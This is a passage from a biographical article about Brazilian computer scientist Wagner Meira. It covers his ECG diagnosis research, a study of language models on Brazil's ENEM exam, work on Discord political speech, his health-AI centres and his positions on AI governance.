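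The cardiologists had written their reports as free text, so the researchers first had to turn them into labels. They used the lazy associative classifier that Meira had developed with Veloso and Zaki, and checked its labels against an established ECG program from the University of Glasgow. Medical students, supervised by a cardiologist, spent several months reviewing the 34,512 ECGs that remained in doubt.

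Older programs measure the waves and intervals in an ECG and base a diagnosis on those measurements. The new network learned directly from the raw signal, using an image-recognition design adapted to signals that change over time. It gave a separate score for each of six abnormalities because a patient can have several at once.

For the test, two cardiologists labelled 827 new ECGs, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers then compared the network with two cardiology residents, two emergency residents and two medical students, who each read half of the ECGs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of diagnoses that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect score is 1.

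| Abnormality | Cases | Network | Cardiology residents | Emergency residents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block (slow conduction to the lower chambers) | 28 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Right bundle branch block (delay on the right side) | 34 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Left bundle branch block (delay on the left side) | 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 16 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
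| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 13 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast heartbeat) | 36 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The network matched or beat every group on every abnormality, but some of these scores rest on very few cases. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the network and the cardiology residents both found 10 of the 13 cases, and their scores differed only because the residents raised three false alarms. *Automatic Diagnosis of Short-Duration 12-Lead ECG using a Deep Convolutional Network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018), a first version of the work, reported that the model had outperformed the cardiology residents. The later paper repeated this in its abstract but noted in its discussion that the advantage was not statistically significant. The wording of its conclusion, "at least as good as", is a fairer summary. The test also covered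 only six abnormalities and did not include heart attacks.

Meira kept working on the subject with the same group. dblp lists papers from 2020 on explaining the neural network's diagnoses to cardiologists, one from 2022 on detecting high blood pressure from ECGs, and one from 2025 on a newer neural network design. *CODE-II* (2025), a dataset from the same telehealth network, comes with a model that builds on the earlier design and covers 66 kinds of diagnosis.

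In 2019 the researchers had also said that a next step was to recognise normal ECGs. The network handled more than 2,000 ECGs a day, so a program that could reliably identify the normal ones would leave cardiologists more time for difficult cases. NIAR-Saúde, a UFMG project on responsible AI in health, lists two papers from 2025 on such a program. Antonio Luiz Ribeiro and Antônio H. Ribeiro co-wrote both, but Meira did not.

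### Language models and the national exam

Every year, millions of Brazilians take the ENEM, the national university entrance exam. The government publishes their answers without names, together with information about their families. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, again including Meira and Almeida, used these data in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) to study whether language models answer like any particular social group. They gave the 2022 exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text.

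The models answered 87 to 95 percent of the humanities questions correctly, but only 23 to 29 percent of the mathematics questions. These scores are now out of date. They also understate what the two GPT models could do at the time, because the researchers had them answer without first working through the problem.

In most subjects, the models' answers were closest to those of the richest students. This could reflect a social bias, or only the fact that richer students and the models both got more answers right. To separate the two explanations, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to give the same answers as each student. For GPT-3.5, the student's share of correct answers explained 89 percent of the variation in this likelihood, and adding the student's social background did not improve the prediction. They found no sign that the models favoured the answers of richer students.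 But an exam with one correct answer to each question leaves little room for a social bias to appear, so the result is weak evidence about how the models behave elsewhere.

The essays differed more clearly. A simple program that looked only at which words an essay contained told the students' essays and the three models' essays apart with 98 percent accuracy. The models also wrote shorter sentences. The researchers had only 61 human essays, 27 of them with the top mark, and no examiners graded the models' work.

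In 2025 Meira published another paper on language models, about how they separate the text from the mathematics in word problems. His co-authors included Mark Crovella, with whom he had written the report on lost cycles 30 years earlier.

### Politics on Discord

On the chat platform Discord, users create and largely moderate their own communities, called servers. In *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues (2025) collected over 30 million messages posted on 81 public political servers from January 1 to November 12, 2024. Three reviewers used the servers' names and descriptions to class 7 as Republican, 9 as Democratic and 65 as unaligned.

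To find out which words belonged to which side, the researchers gave each word a score:

score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*),

where *r* and *d* are the word's share of all words on Republican and Democratic servers. A word three times as common on the Republican side scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and one that only Democrats use scores −1. "Market" and "libertarian" were strongly Republican words, while "pronouns" and "comrade" were strongly Democratic.

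The main finding is that sexist messages became more common on Republican servers, and to a lesser extent on Democratic ones, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in July, while racist messages did not. The researchers detected hate speech with a language model trained on tweets. Sexist hate speech peaked at only 0.55 percent of messages. The unaligned servers, which produced the great majority of all messages, also had consistently high levels of hate speech. The sample included only seven Republican servers, so one or two very active communities could have strongly affected the result.

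NIAR-Saúde features only one 2026 publication by Meira among its recent work. The article, written in Portuguese with five others and published in April, is about who controls data in the age of AI.

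## National institutes, honours and current roles (2008–2026)

Meira has held senior posts in three of Brazil's National Institutes of Science and Technology (INCTs, from the Portuguese initials). Each INCT is a network, based at one university, of researchers at several universities who keep their jobs but share a programme and a budget. The federal government launched the scheme in 2008, and CNPq, the research council that supported Meira's doctorate, selects the institutes in competitive rounds.

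### Institutes, department and society

Meira's first national institute was InWeb, which researched the web and won its funding in the 2008 round. He led its knowledge discovery track, the part closest to his work in data mining. He was later vice-chair of a second institute, INCT-Cyber. An undated biography on FreeTechBooks, a catalogue of free textbooks, lists both posts and describes him as the current chair of his department. It mentions a conference from 2019 and credits him with more than 230 papers. A biography from January 2026 gives more than 300, so the FreeTechBooks one probably dates from around 2020.

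Meira had left the post of head of DCC by February 2025, when Raquel Prates signed UFMG's *Declaração de Anuência* (2025) as head. The head signs such documents for the department, for instance when its professors want to join outside projects.

From 2019 to 2023, Meira was also a director of the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC), responsible for cooperation with other scientific societies. The SBC is the largest scientific society for computing in Latin America. According to Sociedade Brasileira de Computação's *Chapa para Diretoria da SBC 2025-2027*, the programme of a later team of directors, it has 29 special committees, each representing a field, and organises or supports about 50 events a year, which draw some 12,000 people. That team wanted closer ties with societies in Brazil and abroad so that SBC members could benefit from their events and services. Meira's duties were presumably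 similar.

In 2023, CNPq approved the third institute, IAIA, an INCT for artificial intelligence. Meira is its vice-coordinator, according to the biography printed with Carvalho, Medeiros and Meira's *Promoção da Evolução Responsável de Inteligência Artificial e Tecnologias Correlatas* (2026). The article's first author, André de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo, coordinates another INCT, on AI for social good. He was vice-president of the SBC during the four years when Meira was a director.

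### Honours

Meira holds the rank of Commander, the lower of two, in the National Order of Scientific Merit, which the federal government awards for contributions to science. His 2026 biography gives the title but no year.

He has been a CNPq researcher since 2002, the year he became an associate professor. This most likely means he holds one of the council's productivity grants, for which established researchers compete. He has also received a Faculty Award from IBM and several Faculty Research Awards from Google. Companies use such awards to fund professors' work at universities.

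He was program chair of SDM, the data mining conference of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, in 2016, and of WebSci, an Association for Computing Machinery conference on the web and its effects on society, in 2019. A program chair oversees the review and selection of papers. Data mining and the web were the two fields he had worked in longest since leaving parallel computing. He has also served on the editorial board of the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

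### CI-IA Saúde

Most of Meira's current posts concern health. The older of his two health organisations is the Innovation Center on Artificial Intelligence for Health (CI-IA Saúde), which DCC coordinates. It was one of six winners in a programme for applied AI research run by the federal science ministry and FAPESP, São Paulo state's research funding agency. The Minas Gerais government announced the result in May 2021 in Agência Minas' *Minas Gerais terá Centro de Inteligência Artificial em Saúde*, which named the centre's leaders as Virgílio Almeida, Meira and Tom (Antonio Luiz) Ribeiro, who led the electrocardiogram project.

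The budget was R$15 million, just under US$3 million at the time. The federal government was to pay a third, and private companies and Fapemig, the research funding agency of Minas Gerais, would pay the rest. Divided among 130 researchers over five years, this comes to about R$23,000 per researcher a year. That is far too little for salaries, though most of the researchers presumably already had university posts. Meira and his co-authors on the SBC's AI plan later complained that Brazil gives its AI centres much less than similar centres receive abroad, even in countries with smaller economies.

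Four partners from outside the public universities help to pay for the research and also supply data and practical problems. CI-IA Saúde names them as Unimed-BH, a medical cooperative that sells health plans in Belo Horizonte, the AI company Kunumi, the chip maker Intel and Facens, a private university centre. The research has five fronts:

- preventing disease and improving quality of life
- diagnosis, prognosis and screening
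- treatment, including treatment adapted to the individual patient
- the management of health systems
- epidemics and disasters

The centre dates its founding to 2021, but its grant runs from August 2023 to July 2028, according to FAPESP's *Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence in Health (CIIA-Health)*, which lists Almeida as the head. He was still leading the centre as executive director in July 2026, according to CI-IA Saúde's *Boletim Julho, 2026* (2026). Meira belongs to the group that runs the centre with him. The group met in December 2025 to review the year and plan the next one, according to CI-IA Saúde's *Boletim Janeiro, 2026* (2026).

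According to the document that Prates signed in 2025, Meira also takes part in 12 of the centre's projects, while no other professor in the department takes part in more than four. Their subjects include sepsis in intensive care, the effectiveness of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, hospital readmissions for heart failure, and palliative care for people with cancer. One project, which he shares with Almeida, audits language models used in health. Colleagues from his department also work on nine of the 12 projects, so he probably advises on many of them.

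Meetings and abstracts make up much of the centre's visible output. CI-IA Saúde's *Boletim Fevereiro, 2026* (2026), for example, announces a volume of 44 abstracts from its third symposium. Researchers from the centre also took part in a UFMG project, led by Zilma Reis of the university's medical school, that produced a device since adopted by SUS, Brazil's public health system. The device shines light on the sole of a newborn's foot and uses AI to estimate how premature the baby is and how mature its lungs are.

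### NIAR-Saúde and the secure room

Meira coordinates the newer organisation, the Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health (NIAR-Saúde), a joint project of UFMG and the Ministry of Health that started work in September 2025. Its more than 60 members include doctors, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists. The two organisations overlap a good deal. Almeida, who directs CI-IA Saúde, is an ordinary researcher at NIAR-Saúde, according to NIAR-Saúde's *Our Team*.

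NIAR-Saúde divides its work into seven goals, each with its own coordinators. Three are medical pilot projects. Ribeiro's team is developing automatic diagnosis for electrocardiograms, and the telehealth network now reads about 10,000 of these a day. Deborah Malta's team predicts chronic diseases from data about people's health and social circumstances, and Mariangela Cherchiglia's team analyses the records of cancer patients treated by SUS in Belo Horizonte. Two other goals are to provide a service that gives researchers access to health data and to offer courses on responsible AI.

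Meira coordinates the remaining two goals. One is a computing platform on which others can build and use AI systems for health, and which records where the data came from and what happened to them. He shares this task with Dorgival Guedes, with whom he developed the Anthill and Anteater systems 20 years earlier. The other goal is technology transfer, or getting what the project develops into use elsewhere.

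All of this requires real medical records, which are hard to share safely. Removing names is often not enough, because a rare disease together with an age and a home town can identify a patient. On 6 March 2026, NIAR-Saúde opened a secure room for such data at UFMG's medical school. Researchers usually work with the data inside such a room instead of receiving copies, so the institution can control what they see and take away. CI-IA Saúde's *Boletim Março, 2026* (2026) describes the work there as controlled, monitored and in line with the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. NIAR-Saúde's *News* also calls the room "auditable". Both publications call UFMG the first Brazilian university with such a room.

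### FIAR

NIAR-Saúde bases its work on five principles: transparency, fairness, privacy and security, good data management, and clear rules and responsibilities for AI. These principles alone do not tell a hospital whether a particular program is acceptable, so the group developed a framework called FIAR. It presented the framework in Barcelona in 2026 at Data for Policy, a conference on the use of data in government. The paper, *From Principles to Longitudinal AI Governance*, has nine authors, with Marisa Vasconcelos first, Meira eighth and Almeida last.

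According to NIAR-Saúde, FIAR translates each principle into evidence and maturity levels. A maturity level, an idea from software engineering, is a grade for how firmly an organisation has established a practice. For example, evidence of fairness in a program that forecasts hospital admissions might be a comparison of its errors in different states. A team that had never made the comparison would be at the bottom of the scale, one that had made it once would be higher, and one that repeated it regularly and corrected the gaps it found would be near the top.

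"Longitudinal" in the paper's title means that the checks continue over time. This matters in health because a program can pass every test before its release and still get worse later, which a single approval would miss. For example, a forecast based on past winters may fail when a new virus spreads or when hospitals change how they record admissions.

A grade for good practice measures what a team does and only indirectly how well the program works. A team could document its comparisons perfectly and still run a program that serves some patients badly. The grade's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the higher levels require good results as well as good records.

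The group has tried its approach on a forecast of admissions for respiratory disease, using SUS data. Ramon Pereira presented the study in June 2026 at a Brazilian symposium on computing in health, and Meira is the last of its seven authors. The study compares the model's fairness across Brazil's states and includes procedures for auditing the model and explaining its forecasts. NIAR-Saúde (2026) calls it one of the first studies to apply the group's framework for assessing responsibility, which is probably FIAR or an early version of it. The study's title fairly describes it as a "methodological illustration". It can show that the checks are feasible, but the people who built the model also assessed it, whereas the YouTube audit tested a company's system from outside.

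### Positions on AI policy

Meira has co-written at least three texts on AI policy. The most detailed is the SBC's plan for AI in Brazil, *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with eight other researchers. It covers training, research, companies, ethics and cooperation between fields. Its most ambitious target is for half of all Brazilians to understand the basics of AI in the medium term, and everyone in the long term. The researchers also argue that if Brazil does not develop its own AI for its most important needs, it will depend on other countries and lose some of its sovereignty.

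On ethics, they want AI systems to work equally well for different groups of people. They call for audits of algorithms and for public test data that reflect Brazil's diversity. An invented example shows why the test data matter. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of the cases of a disease in the southeast but only 70 percent in the Amazon. If 90 of the 100 cases in the test come from the southeast, the program finds

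81 + 7 = 88 cases,

and its overall score of 88 percent looks good. Separate results for the Amazon would not settle the matter either, since three missed cases out of ten could be bad luck. Only a test with many more patients from the Amazon would reliably reveal the problem.

Paes and her co-authors also say that regulation must not hinder the development of AI. In their chapter on companies, they ask the government to simplify existing rules so that firms can introduce new technology faster. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for audits, since companies tend to call rules like mandatory audits a hindrance. An audit costs money, requires access to a system and may delay its release.

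The plan deals with this by spreading the work over three phases:

| Phase | Regulation | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | A minimal law that gives companies legal certainty | Creating courses and teaching materials |
| Medium term | A robust legal framework | Improving the technical methods for building systems responsibly |
| Long term | No further step | Public understanding of AI's benefits and risks; a change in the kind of products and services on offer |

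There is a good argument for this order. A law cannot sensibly require an audit before there are agreed methods and test data for it, and Paes and colleagues want legislators to revisit the law regularly because the field changes so fast. But the phases have no dates, none of them includes audits, and it is unclear who would carry the audits out. If the second phase were delayed, companies could operate under the minimal law for years.

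The researchers also recommend that the government consult AI specialists when it drafts the law. This is reasonable, since badly informed rules could ban harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. But the specialists stand to gain from rules that let their field grow, and the same plan asks for more public money for it. Also consulting patients and others whom the systems affect would balance this.

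Also in 2024, Meira wrote an article on the role of computer science in AI governance with Virgílio Almeida and Jussara Almeida, another professor in his department. His most recent policy article, written with Carvalho and former SBC president Claudia Bauzer Medeiros, appeared in the society's magazine, *Computação Brasil*, in January 2026. The three object to using "AI" to mean only large language models, and ask for support for the field's other branches and its mathematical foundations. They also want chips and data centres that use less water and energy.

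Carvalho and colleagues identify three challenges for ethical AI. Developers need tools and procedures for building ethical principles into a system from the first design onward. Regulators need a sound basis for rules that ensure systems meet ethical standards. Universities and technical schools need to teach ethics and regulation alongside the technology. All three are difficult because the principles are abstract, and what they require can vary between cultures and legal systems, or even within one institution.

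They propose starting with clear requirements. For each one, someone must choose a measure, set an acceptable threshold and check whether a system meets it, possibly with formal accreditation for systems that do. For the forecast of hospital admissions, one requirement could be that the average error in any state is at most a fifth larger than in the country as a whole. Such a limit would make an audit much easier, because the auditor would know what counts as failure. Choosing the limit is a political decision as well as a technical one, because it determines how much worse a service some people have to accept.

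The 2026 article does not repeat the SBC plan's warning that regulation could hinder development. The article is only a few pages long, so the omission is weak evidence that Meira or his co-authors had changed their minds.

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine issued its own rules on AI in February 2026. They leave final responsibility for every diagnosis and treatment with the doctor and require human supervision. CI-IA Saúde welcomed them in its March bulletin as a first step but pointed out that they lack objective criteria for classifying risk, standards for clinical testing and any mechanism for audits.
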